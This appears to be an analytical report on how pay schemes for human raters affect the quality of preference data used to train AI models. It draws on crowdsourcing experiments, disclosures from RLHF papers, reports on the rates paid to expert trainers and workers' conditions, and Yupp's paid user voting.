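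Once a bonus is large, raising it further may not help. Yin and colleagues offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of a one-cent fee, either for clicking a button more than 400 times in three minutes or for finding all five differences between two pictures. Each person did the same kind of task twice. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect on quality or on the time people spent. Ho and colleagues point out that even the four-cent bonus was four times the fee, so people may already have been trying their hardest. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether they were.

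The size of the bonus did matter when it changed between the two tasks. People whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found fewer differences in the second task, and their results worsened by 0.62 differences more than those of people offered 4 cents both times. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 produced a relative gain of 0.30 differences. Yin and colleagues kept only people who correctly remembered whether the bonus had changed, so these figures describe people who were attentive to the money. The results suggest that a buyer who starts with a generous bonus and later cuts it could get worse work than one who paid little from the beginning.

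The effect of a bonus also depends on the target for earning it. In the proofreading task, a target of 25% of the mistakes others had found worked about as well as a target of 75%, though the evidence for the lower target was weaker. A target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up.

The worst target was "at least five mistakes". In an article with 20 mistakes, this is almost the same as 25%, but workers given the number found 1.9 fewer mistakes than workers given the percentage. They also did worse than workers with no bonus. Workers did not know how many mistakes there were, so they may have taken five as a sign that the buyer expected little.

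### Tasks that more effort does not improve

Ho and colleagues found two tasks on which a dollar bonus made little or no difference. One was copying out handwritten text. People without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two passages, accuracy was 92.3% without the bonus and 93.5% with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

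The other task was transcribing short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was 75.4%, so people had plenty of room to improve. Ho and colleagues tried bonuses for getting 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right, and none of them helped. Paying people more may not help them make out words they can't understand.

Extra time was less strongly associated with better results on these tasks than on the successful ones. Among people without a bonus, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers on the picture pairs. In the two transcription tasks, people who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort produces better work, and argue that a quality bonus is likely to help only on such tasks. Their findings fit Camerer and Hogarth's (1999) review of 74 papers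 on laboratory experiments, in which performance pay improved results on tasks where effort helps, such as recall and clerical work.

Ho and colleagues express a worker's choice as a formula. The worker picks the level of quality, q, that gives the highest value of:

p × P(fee | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the fee, b is the bonus and c(q) is the burden of working to quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of how likely each payment is.

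Suppose a worker would need an extra $0.30 to make careful work worth the effort. The worker thinks care would raise the chance of being paid the fee from 90% to 98%, and the chance of earning a bonus from 20% to 60%. With a $0.50 fee and no bonus, care adds only 0.08 × $0.50 = $0.04 to the worker's expected pay, so the worker hurries. A $1 bonus would add another 0.4 × $1 = $0.40, enough to make the worker careful, while a 5-cent bonus would add only $0.02. Tripling the fee to $1.50 without a bonus would raise the gain from care to $0.12, enough only for workers who mind the extra effort less.

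A bonus does less to encourage care when the two responses being compared are close in quality, because a careful rater is then only slightly more likely than a careless one to do well on most checks. If care raises the chance of earning a $1 bonus from 50% to 55%, being careful is worth only five cents more to the rater. A rater who needs at least 25 cents to justify the extra effort would require a bonus of more than $5. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues likewise treat monitoring and bonuses as complements, since better checks make a bonus more effective.

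Workers must also believe that the buyer will pay. In the survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 73% of Mechanical Turk workers said that bonuses increase their effort, and 49% said that higher pay does. But some added that a bonus means little unless the buyer has a good reputation, because buyers can take as long as they like to pay it. These answers are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how the respondents worked.

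### Clear instructions can matter more than money

A rater who doesn't know what the buyer wants may work hard without doing any better. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), 307 people judged whether each of 100 building entrances was accessible to a wheelchair user. One group got a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. A second got detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, and a third got an incomplete version of those rules. About half of each group could earn £3 on top of a £4.50 fee if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

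The detailed rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6%. The bonus raised it from 78.2% to 80.1% on average, but the gain was statistically clear only among people with the detailed rules. People with both the rules and the bonus reached 86.7%. People who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each picture, so they were probably trying harder. But extra time was associated with higher accuracy only for people who had the detailed rules, even though the pictures were the same.

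A buyer can weigh these gains against collecting more labels. In the coin-flip model, the number of judgments needed is proportional to 1/η², where η is the share of items that people judge properly. Raising this share from η₀ to η₁ therefore justifies paying up to (η₁/η₀)² times as much per judgment. If every properly judged picture gets the correct label, η equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

By this measure, the bonus raised η from 0.564 to 0.602, which is worth paying about 14% more per label. But the bonus raised pay by 67% for everyone who earned it, so it was good value only if about one person in five or fewer earned it. The true share was almost certainly higher, because average accuracy was at the pass mark of 80%. The detailed rules raised η from 0.498 to 0.712, which is worth about as much as doubling the number of labels.

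The calculation assumes that errors are random, but many of these were not. People with the vague standard were right about only 60% of the inaccessible entrances, compared with 76% for people with the detailed rules. If most people misjudge the same entrance, collecting more labels will not correct the error, so clear rules can be worth even more than the calculation suggests.

Laux and colleagues had labeled the pictures according to their own detailed rules, so a rater given the vague standard could lose marks for sensibly deciding that a gentle ramp needed no handrail. This problem would be more serious in preference data. A buyer who tells raters to prefer answers that cite a source will get more consistent judgments but learn less about what the raters themselves prefer. Laux and colleagues accept that detailed rules are a poor choice when the buyer wants a range of views.

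### Which preference judgments respond to effort?

If two answers offer different proofs, a rater who works through each step may find an error that a quick reader would miss. Similarly, a rater who opens a cited source can see whether it supports the claim. More effort probably improves these judgments, at least for raters with the necessary knowledge. Someone who can't follow the proof may gain as little from another ten minutes as the people who couldn't make out the accents.

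When raters choose the kinder of two tones, spending more time than it takes to read both answers may not help, because their first impression may be what the buyer wants to know. Thinking for longer could even make the judgment less useful if the chatbot's users will read its answers only once.

Many pairs involve judgments of both taste and fact. One answer may have a more pleasant tone while the other is more accurate, so a rater who checks the facts may choose the less pleasant one. Zhang and colleagues traced more disagreements to taste and vague prompts than to mistakes. Checking could therefore settle some of them, but many would remain however hard the raters worked. The experts in *GDPval* agreed about as often as the raters in much quicker projects, although the experts judged much more complicated material.

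The effect of pay may also depend on how interesting the work is. According to Laux and colleagues, several reviews of earlier research found that money improves performance on dull tasks, but their findings on interesting tasks conflict. A rater might enjoy the first few comparisons and be bored by the five-hundredth, so the effect of a bonus could change as the job goes on.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out whether a task is effort-responsive. The buyer pays a few people a flat fee, records how long each one takes, and plots the quality of their work against time. If quality tends to rise with time, a quality bonus may be worth trying.

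To do this with preference data, the buyer first needs a measure of quality. For factual answers, the buyer could plant a false citation or a wrong step in one answer of each pair, as Ho and colleagues planted spelling mistakes, and count how often raters choose the unaltered one. For matters of taste, the buyer could have raters judge some pairs again a few days later and check whether those who spent longer judging were more consistent. Consistency is a weaker measure because a rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

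The plot can overstate or understate the benefit of extra time. Conscientious raters may be both slower and more accurate, in which case paying a careless rater to slow down might not help. The buyer could test this by offering a bonus to a randomly chosen half of the raters. Hard pairs also take longer and produce more mistakes, so in a plot of individual judgments, quality could fall with time even if care improved every judgment. Giving every rater the same pairs and plotting each rater's average avoids this problem. The pilot should also use the final instructions, because extra time helped in the wheelchair experiment only when the rules were complete.

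A pilot of this kind would still not show how higher pay changes who takes the job. In their proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues varied the terms only after people had accepted the job, so that the groups would be comparable. A buyer who openly raises the fee may attract people who could not afford to work for less, including experts who can check a proof. The workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* wanted a median of at least $12 an hour. But one worker explained that when the fee is unusually high, people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take the rest.

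### The missing experiment on preference pairs

Nobody appears to have published a randomized comparison of pay schemes for judging pairs of language-model answers. The closest work is an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Liu and colleagues hired raters through Prolific and paid them a fixed sum plus a bonus for choosing the expected answer on every hidden test question. They offered every rater the bonus, so the experiment does not show how the raters would have worked without it.

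Liu and colleagues also used only pairs where a reward model gave the preferred answer at least a 90% chance of winning. This makes careless work easier to detect but leaves out the close pairs that buyers most want raters to judge.

A direct comparison of pay rates would need many more judgments on pairs where careful raters are almost evenly split. Suppose a bonus raises the share of pairs that raters judge carefully from 50% to 70%, and they guess on the rest. On pairs where 95% of careful raters prefer the same answer, the share of all raters choosing that answer would rise from 72.5% to 81.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, the comparison would need about 350 judgments with the bonus and 350 without it. On pairs where only 55% of careful raters prefer the same answer, the share would rise from 52.5% to 53.5%, and the comparison would need about 40,000 judgments per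 group.

Both figures assume that the judgments are independent. Judgments by the same rater usually are not, so a real experiment would need more of them. Even so, at $0.10 a judgment, 80,000 judgments would cost $8,000 before bonuses, which a large AI developer could easily afford.

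## Does paying by the hour avoid the problem?

An hourly wage removes the reward for hurrying. At $15 an hour, a rater who judges 60 pairs in an hour earns no more than one who judges 20, but the buyer pays 25 cents per judgment for the faster rater and 75 cents for the slower one. The higher price may be worth it if the slower rater uses the extra time to check facts, but not if they spend that time not working.

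An hourly wage doesn't reward care either. A rater who clicks at random and then rests for two minutes earns as much as one who reads for two minutes, and both leave the same record. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued for a fixed wage on the assumption that workers don't mind working, up to a certain point. A rater who finds the job dull from the start has a reason to do as little as the buyer will tolerate, however the buyer pays.

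### Timers, monitoring and targets

Buyers who pay for time want to know that the rater is working. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, notes that hourly projects often use time-tracking tools such as Hubstaff, and it advises buyers to watch for raters whose times are far outside the usual range. Such tools can show that someone is at the screen, but not how well they are judging. De Langis and colleagues knew which words their raters had uncovered, but even this information did not separate raters who agreed from raters who disagreed.

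Many buyers also set an expected time for each task. Suppose a buyer pays $18 an hour and expects a comparison to take five minutes. The table shows what a rater earns for one comparison under three rules, with the equivalent hourly rate in brackets.

| Rule | Done in 3 minutes | Done in 5 minutes | Done in 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all time worked | $0.90 ($18) | $1.50 ($18) | $2.40 ($18) |
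| Pay for time worked, up to five minutes | $0.90 ($18) | $1.50 ($18) | $1.50 ($11.25) |
| Pay for five minutes, whatever the time taken | $1.50 ($30) | $1.50 ($18) | $1.50 ($11.25) |

Paying for five minutes however long a comparison takes is a piece rate of $1.50. Capping paid time at five minutes acts like a piece rate only on slow comparisons. The rater gains nothing by finishing in three minutes instead of five, but works for free after the fifth minute. Mercor suggests a cap as one way to control costs, but warns that it discourages raters from taking on complex tasks.

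A buyer can also pay for all time worked but drop raters who average more than five minutes per comparison. A rater who needs six minutes to judge a pair properly must then rush or risk losing the job. The pressure to rush is still weaker than under a piece rate, because a rater who already meets the target earns nothing extra by going faster. Unlike a cap on each comparison, a target for the average lets raters save time on obvious pairs and spend it on hard ones.

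Researchers who use crowdsourcing sites often start with an hourly target and convert it into a fee per item. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) set a target of at least $10 an hour for people labeling research abstracts. The fee was $0.05 plus $0.17 for each minute the task was expected to take, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute. This came to about $0.30 an abstract, or $11.36 an hour for someone who took 96 seconds, as the researchers' own expert did. Someone who took 30 seconds would have made about $36 an hour. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a fee of $0.15 for an item that takes about a minute.

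### An experiment with three forms of pay

*Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared payment by time with two kinds of piece rate, using a task adapted from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around distant stars. Each volunteer sees a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days and draws a box around any dip that a passing planet might have caused. Small dips are easy to confuse with noise, so even a careful person misses some dips and marks some noise by mistake.

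Mao and colleagues used 250 graphs with simulated planets and 750 without, so they could check the answers. They randomly assigned workers on Mechanical Turk to be paid by the minute, the graph or the box. Pay did not depend on accuracy. They required at least five seconds on each graph, allowed at most eight boxes, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity to prevent the most obvious abuses. Workers could stop whenever they liked, up to a limit of one hour or 200 graphs.

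In a pilot, the researchers set each rate so that someone who worked like a volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour. But workers paid by the graph worked fast enough to earn $8.06 an hour, and those paid by the box drew enough boxes to earn $10.99. The researchers cut these two rates to 3.31 cents a graph and 1.97 cents a box, then repeated the experiment with 356 new workers.

| | Paid by the minute | Paid by the graph | Paid by the box | Volunteers |
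|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 | None |
| Seconds per graph | 34.7 | 21.4 | 28.0 | Not comparable |
| Boxes per graph | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.25 |
| Share of boxes that marked a real dip | 71.3% | 66.0% | 63.5% | 65.6% |
| Share of real dips found | 49.7% | 45.4% | 48.5% | 51.8% |
| Share of time inactive | 14.9% | 9.7% | 10.1% | Not reported |

Workers did more of whatever earned them money. Those paid by the box drew about 40% more boxes than the others, and more of their boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that these workers may "see" more planets without intending to cheat. A buyer who paid raters for every fault they reported in a chatbot's answer could expect a similar bias.

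Workers paid by the graph were the fastest and found the fewest planets, especially on the hardest graphs. Those paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph and were the most accurate of the paid groups. Less than half of the extra time was idle. Excluding recorded pauses, they still spent roughly 29 seconds on each graph, compared with 19 for workers paid by the graph.

Paying by the minute improved accuracy but cost about 40% more per graph, at about 4.6 cents compared with 3.3 cents when workers were paid by the graph. With a fixed budget and plenty of graphs, a buyer would find about 27% more dips by paying per graph, because workers would get through many more graphs.

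The same trade-off applies to preference data. In the coin-flip model, a judgment's value is proportional to η², where η is the share of pairs that raters judge properly. Paying 40% more per judgment is therefore worthwhile if it raises η by at least 18%, for example from 50% to 59%. A smaller improvement could be enough if hurried raters tend to pick the longer answer, since buying more of their judgments would not correct that error. We can't predict from the astronomy results how much η would rise, because nobody knows how similar the two tasks are.

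The workers paid by the minute could have done much less than they did. Timers deterred some idling, but many workers were also worried about quality. In an exit survey, many said they had stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared that a rejection would damage their record, and some didn't want to submit bad data. Each person did the job only once, for an hour at most, whereas a rater on a contract lasting months has more time to learn what the buyer notices.

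### What developers disclosed from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI paid raters by the hour in two early projects, but it also used other measures to keep them careful. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters first went through paid training. The researchers kept those who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers' own choices, and later fired the weakest performers. Raters therefore had to be reasonably quick to stay on the project, even though speed earned them no extra money.

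For *WebGPT*, contractors did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the work by hand. Comparisons took about ten minutes on average because the full procedure included checking whether each claim had a reliable source. The researchers also asked contractors whether they had found any shortcuts. The vast majority of survey responses described the pay as fair, although a significant minority called the work repetitive.

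OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The data-collection section of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) does not specify how much they were paid or whether they were paid by the hour or per judgment. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair.

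An hourly wage also avoids the need to price each judgment, which can be awkward. In the InstructGPT project, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers turned each ranking into a comparison for every possible pair. Four answers give six comparisons, while nine give 36. A fee per comparison would therefore have paid six times as much for ranking nine answers as for ranking four, although the rater had only a little over twice as many to read.

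For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic paid workers from Upwork by the hour and workers from Mechanical Turk by the task. The researchers reported that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations, but that the Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. The main team of about 30 workers was split roughly evenly between the two sites, but those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons.

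That is about four to six times as much data per person, but the difference does not measure the effect of pay. The Mechanical Turk workers chose to take on more work and also had a reason to finish conversations quickly, and the two sites may attract different people. The researchers based their view of quality on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

The researchers also had to adjust their task fees frequently. When Anthropic introduced a slower system for generating answers, workers alerted the researchers, who raised the fee. The researchers also often paid bonuses to people who lost time to technical problems. With hourly pay, the buyer covers such delays automatically.

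Two other papers give pay rates. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had people try to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. It paid $20 an hour on Upwork and between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk, where workers could complete at least two sets an hour. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average, for crowd workers who worked eight hours a day, with weekends off.

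### Experts on hourly rates

By 2026, many advertised jobs in AI training were for specialists at much higher hourly rates. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. The job-listing site AITraining.jobs, in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a median of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms. Typical rates ran from $35 to $150. The listings cover many kinds of work besides comparing answers.

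Rates vary widely between platforms, even for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs found a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Advertised rates don't show how many people got the jobs or how many hours they worked.

Some platforms still pay by the task. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who worked for five platforms and earned 5 to 25 US cents a task. Meanwhile, Outlier was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in subjects such as biology.

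The change in the work helps explain the use of hourly pay. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI models, developers now pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. On one project at Mercor, people spent several hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a long list of criteria for judging answers. A fair fee for a task like that is hard to set in advance.

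High rates also make slow work more expensive. At $50 an hour, a ten-minute comparison like those in *WebGPT* costs $8.33, and at $400 it costs about $67. If raters were idle 15% of the time, as in the astronomy experiment, the buyer would lose $7.50 an hour at the lower rate and $60 at the higher one. Buyers who hire experts therefore have more reason to monitor them.

### The case for each form of pay

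Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project, but it takes a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so it makes more money when they work longer or at higher rates. It acknowledges that this kind of arrangement can tempt a supplier to recommend overqualified people.

Mercor mainly argues that raters who earn a fee per task take shortcuts and choose the easiest tasks, leaving the buyer with too few hard ones. It adds that instructions keep changing during a project, which can alter how long a task takes, and that agreeing on a new price can take weeks. It also argues that a small saving on each item is not worth the risk of having to retrain a model on better data. These points are plausible, and Anthropic's experience with slower models supports the point about changing prices, but Mercor offers no measurements of quality under hourly and per-task pay.

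A buyer's first reason to pay a fee per comparison is that the bill is predictable. Suppose a project needs 10,000 comparisons, and each could take five to 15 minutes. At $50 an hour, the total could be about $42,000 to $125,000. At $8 a comparison, it would be $80,000, and the raters or their employer would bear the risk of slow work. A fee per task also gives the supplier a reason to build better tools, which Mercor acknowledges as an advantage.

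Unlike a uniform hourly wage, a fee per task also rewards expertise. If one lawyer finds the flaw in an answer in 4 minutes and another takes 12, hourly pay gives the second lawyer three times as much for the same judgment. With a fee per task, the faster lawyer earns more per hour and is more likely to stay, much like the productive installers at Safelite. But this works only if the buyer can tell a lawyer who found the flaw from one who guessed.

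Some buyers may prefer to combine hourly and per-task pay. Mercor suggests adding a bonus per task to an hourly wage, perhaps with a quality requirement, so that raters have some reason to keep up their pace. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies that such a bonus works best when raters can save time without reading less closely.

### Time pressure and unpaid hours

Raters' accounts suggest that hourly pay often comes with pressure to hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Some employers give each task an "average estimated time". More than half of the workers with such targets felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

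The survey covers data work in general, and both organizations campaign for better conditions, so its percentages may not apply to all raters. But the complaint is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. If a task takes eight minutes to do well and the target is five, a rater can hurry, work three minutes unpaid, or risk losing the job.

Workers in the survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Someone who earned $435 for 29 paid hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would earn the equivalent of $11.76 an hour. The report also lists unpaid training among the workers' problems. Crowd work has long involved unpaid time. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites an estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, including time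 spent looking for tasks.

Higher-paid raters can face similar uncertainty. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes work paying $150 an hour or more as precarious, even for highly qualified people. A feature on 凤凰网 follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who was unemployed when she was invited to apply to Mercor. The company required her to install monitoring software. She liked the work and the pay was good, but the project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

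Mercor then offered her a job assessing chatbot conversations, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she was too tired to continue, worried that this job might disappear too. Hourly pay gave her no reason to rush her judgments, but her worry about losing the job gave her a reason to keep working when tired, and even a conscientious rater may stop reading closely at that point.

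Uncertainty about future work also weakens the threat of dismissal. A rater who expects ten more weeks at 20 hours a week and $45 an hour would lose $9,000 if the buyer caught them guessing. A rater who expects the project to end after two eight-hour days would lose only $720.

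## What do credits, contests, bounties and tips do to voting by users?

Chatbot users who vote between two answers have no wage or contract at stake. They are well placed to judge which answer helped because they asked the question, but they have little reason to record that judgment. Poor product design is part of the problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) assessed how companies collect feedback on AI products and found that common faults included hard-to-find tools, unclear wording and little thought for what the user gains.

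A company can fix the first two faults without paying anyone. Some companies address the third by rewarding votes with cash, credits or prizes, which changes who votes as well as the number of votes.

### Who votes when votes earn money

Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*, tested the effect of such rewards with an online game. Players explored virtual islands and picked up coins, which the researchers later exchanged for real money. To reach the next island, players chose between two ferries from a fleet of nine. The fastest crossing took two seconds and the slowest 20, so a bad choice left less time for collecting coins. Players who joined a "ferry club" could see the average score other players had given each ferry. After each ride, members could score the ferry from 0 to 100 or decline without penalty.

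After four practice turns, everyone played eight turns in which each rating earned a few coins and eight in which ratings earned nothing. Some players had the paid turns first and others had them last. Accurate and careless ratings earned the same reward. The researchers also ran a simpler version of the game, in which players pulled levers that paid out different numbers of coins.

| | Ferry game | Lever game |
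|---|---|---|
| Share of turns rated without pay | 35% | 37% |
| Share of turns rated with pay | 70% | 51% |
| Players who rated more often when paid | 46% | 29% |
| Accuracy of those players (R²) | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy of the other players (R²) | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The first two rows are shares of turns, although UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most* describes the ferry figures as shares of players. R² is the share of the variation in a player's scores explained by the ferry's real speed or the lever's real payout. By this measure, players who responded to the money were about twice as accurate as those who did not. The comparison excludes anyone who gave fewer than five ratings, so it is weak evidence about people who almost never rate.

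The coins did not seem to make individual players more careful. When the coins stopped halfway through the ferry game, the players who had responded to them gave far fewer ratings (276, down from 803), but their accuracy hardly changed. The size of the reward also made no difference to accuracy. The pool of ratings improved because more of them came from people who rated well.

Tchernichovski and colleagues simulated how many turns it would take to get halfway to a perfect ranking of the ferries. It took about 80 turns with the ratings players gave when paid and more than 500 with the unpaid ratings. If every rating had been perfectly accurate, it would have taken 9 turns with pay and 20 without. The additional ratings players gave when paid would therefore have roughly halved the time on their own, and most of the remaining gain came from greater accuracy.

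The willing raters seem to have been too generous. Players who gave higher scores on average were less accurate, and this accounted for about 27% of the differences in accuracy between players in the ferry game. The pattern persisted when players had to hold down a button for up to three seconds to give an extreme score, so laziness does not fully explain it. In a separate group, players who scored higher on a test of altruism also rated less accurately. Tchernichovski and colleagues are cautious about these explanations because they could not observe players' motives. For example, some competitive players may have posted many bad ratings to gain an advantage over others.

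Part of this benefit could disappear in preference data. A player who scores every ferry between 90 and 100 does little to separate fast ones from slow ones, but a comparison forces the same person to pick a winner. Asking volunteers to compare answers would therefore remove much of their disadvantage if they are only generous, but not if they also pay less attention.

The players were also Mechanical Turk workers earning $9 an hour rather than ordinary users of a product, so even the "volunteers" were paid to play. The researchers removed suspected bots, which made up about 11% of entrants with ordinary work records and under 2% of those with excellent ones. Players with excellent records were also much more accurate, with an average R² of 0.60 compared with 0.34. A company that offers rewards to the public has no such records and may let more bots through.

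Newcomers can be useful even if they are less careful than the volunteers. Suppose 1,000 volunteers cast one vote each and judge 60% of pairs properly. In the coin-flip model, their votes are worth 1,000 × 0.6² = 360 careful ones. The table shows what happens if a reward brings in another 1,000 votes and the company cannot tell the two groups apart.

| Share of pairs that newcomers judge properly | Average for both groups | Value in careful votes |
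|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 60% | 360 |
| 80% | 70% | 980 |
| 40% | 50% | 500 |
| 25% | 42.5% | 361 |
| 0% | 30% | 180 |

When a reward doubles the number of votes, the new voters improve the data if they are at least 41% as careful as the volunteers. If they only guess, they halve the data's value. These figures assume that the volunteers keep voting and that errors are random, so new voters who always pick the longer answer could do more harm.

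### When payment puts willing people off

Some people who would do a favor for nothing decline when offered money for it. Economists call this crowding out. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson offered some Swedish students a small payment to become blood donors. The payment reduced the share of women who were willing by almost half and had no clear effect on men. The drop among women disappeared when students could give the money to charity instead.

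Sun, Dong and McIntyre (*Motivation of User-Generated Content*, 2017) found a similar effect online. After a community began paying its members for product reviews, the total number of reviews fell. Members with few friends on the site wrote many more, but members with many friends wrote far fewer, perhaps because they did not want their friends to think they were writing for the money.

A vote between two chatbot answers is usually private, so that worry should be weaker. But volunteers may have other reasons to stop. Someone who votes to help improve a product might be less willing to after learning that the company values the help at two cents.

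Tchernichovski and colleagues saw no sign of crowding out, and they point to a large study of payments for COVID vaccination that found no harmful side effects either. They note that those payments were small and raised vaccination by only about 5%. Their game lasted 20 turns, too short to show whether people who vote without pay would gradually stop over months. A company could find out by offering the reward to a random half of its users and then withdrawing it. If pay crowds out the motivation to vote, users who voted regularly before the offer should vote less after it ends than similar users who never received it.

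### Yupp's scratch cards

The largest recent attempt to pay ordinary users for preferences was Yupp, a website that opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. Users typed a question, received answers from two or more AI models, picked the best and gave reasons. The number of models on offer grew from about 500 to more than 800. Nico's *Paid to use AI*, an issue of a newsletter about failed startups, reports that Yupp sold the resulting data to AI developers and that 1.3 million people had signed up by the time it closed.

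Users earned credits by voting and spent them on asking questions, which usually cost 50 credits each, according to Bankless' *Yupp*. After each vote, the user scratched a digital card to reveal a reward, which Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* puts at 0 to 250 credits. A thousand credits were worth a dollar. Users could withdraw up to $10 a day and $50 a month through services such as PayPal, but only after reaching a minimum balance, which Tom's Guide gives as 5,000 credits and Bankless as 6,000. According to Make Tech Easier, they also had to be fairly active for a while first.

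Under these terms, Yupp combined several forms of pay. Below the minimum balance, it resembled quota pay, since a user with $4 in credits could not withdraw any of it. Above the minimum, it was closer to a piece rate that varied at random. People who never withdrew cash were voting in exchange for access to AI models, instead of buying a subscription.

The pay was low. If every amount on the cards was equally likely, the average card held 125 credits. The user spent 50 credits on the question, which left 75, or 7.5 cents a round. At that rate, it would take 133 rounds to earn $10 and 667 to earn $50. The reporter for Tom's Guide estimated that users typically earned $1 to $5 an hour, which would take 13 to 67 rounds.

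The same reporter made $6 in about 30 minutes, much faster than the estimate. At 7.5 cents a round, earning $6 would have taken 80 rounds, or one every 22 seconds. Even with the maximum on every card, it would have taken 30 rounds. Yupp gave new users some credits at signup, which may explain part of the difference.

Yupp told users that careful feedback would pay better. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reports that higher-quality feedback earned more credits, but it doesn't explain how the company measured quality. The Tom's Guide reporter noticed that selecting more of the suggested reasons seemed to earn more. If that was the rule, users could raise their pay by ticking extra boxes without rereading the answers.

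Random rewards also make it hard for users to learn that careful votes earn more. Suppose a careful vote earned 20 credits more on average than a careless one, but the amounts on both kinds of card varied as much as if every value from 0 to 250 were equally likely, a standard deviation of about 72 credits. A user would need roughly 100 cards from careful votes and 100 from careless ones before the difference in averages reached two standard errors. Few people would keep such records to earn an extra two cents a vote.

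A fixed reward would make a quality bonus easier to notice. But many people enjoy scratch cards, as they enjoy slot machines, so a company may get more votes for the same money with them. The Tom's Guide reporter liked the game-like design but pointed out that two equally useful votes could earn very different amounts. Bankless found the uneven rewards frustrating. Neither tested whether the cards affected how carefully people voted.

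Paying for votes can also change the questions people ask. Users are valuable as raters mainly because they want an answer and know what would count as a good one. Someone who types a question only to earn a scratch card has no such interest in the answer. Yupp offered ready-made questions, and Tom's Guide told readers that coding, image generation and logic puzzles tended to earn more. A developer who trained on these votes would therefore be training partly on questions people asked to earn money.

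The reward may affect which answers win. The University of Waterloo's *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025) mentions that Yupp's early evaluations showed a strong preference for fast models. This could be because most people dislike waiting, but a user who earns credits for each round also earns more per hour when answers arrive quickly. Comparing users who cashed out with users who never did might have separated the two explanations.

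The cash attracted people who were interested in making money as well as in chatbots. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), published the day after the launch, calls itself a handbook for "degens", a slang term for people who make risky bets on cryptocurrency. It advised them to give rich and varied feedback because Yupp would not reward mindless repetition. That is good advice, but the guide's readers were trying to work out what Yupp would pay for, which may differ from what they preferred.

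Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, accepted that feedback from any one user might be unreliable but argued that combining feedback from millions of users would produce a strong signal. Combining feedback averages out random errors, but not habits many users share, such as picking the faster or longer answer.

In *Investing in Yupp*, a16z crypto, one of the company's investors, explains that each choice produced a digitally signed record and suggests that blockchains could assure developers of the data's quality and origin. A signature can show which account cast a vote and that nobody altered it later, but not that the voter read either answer.

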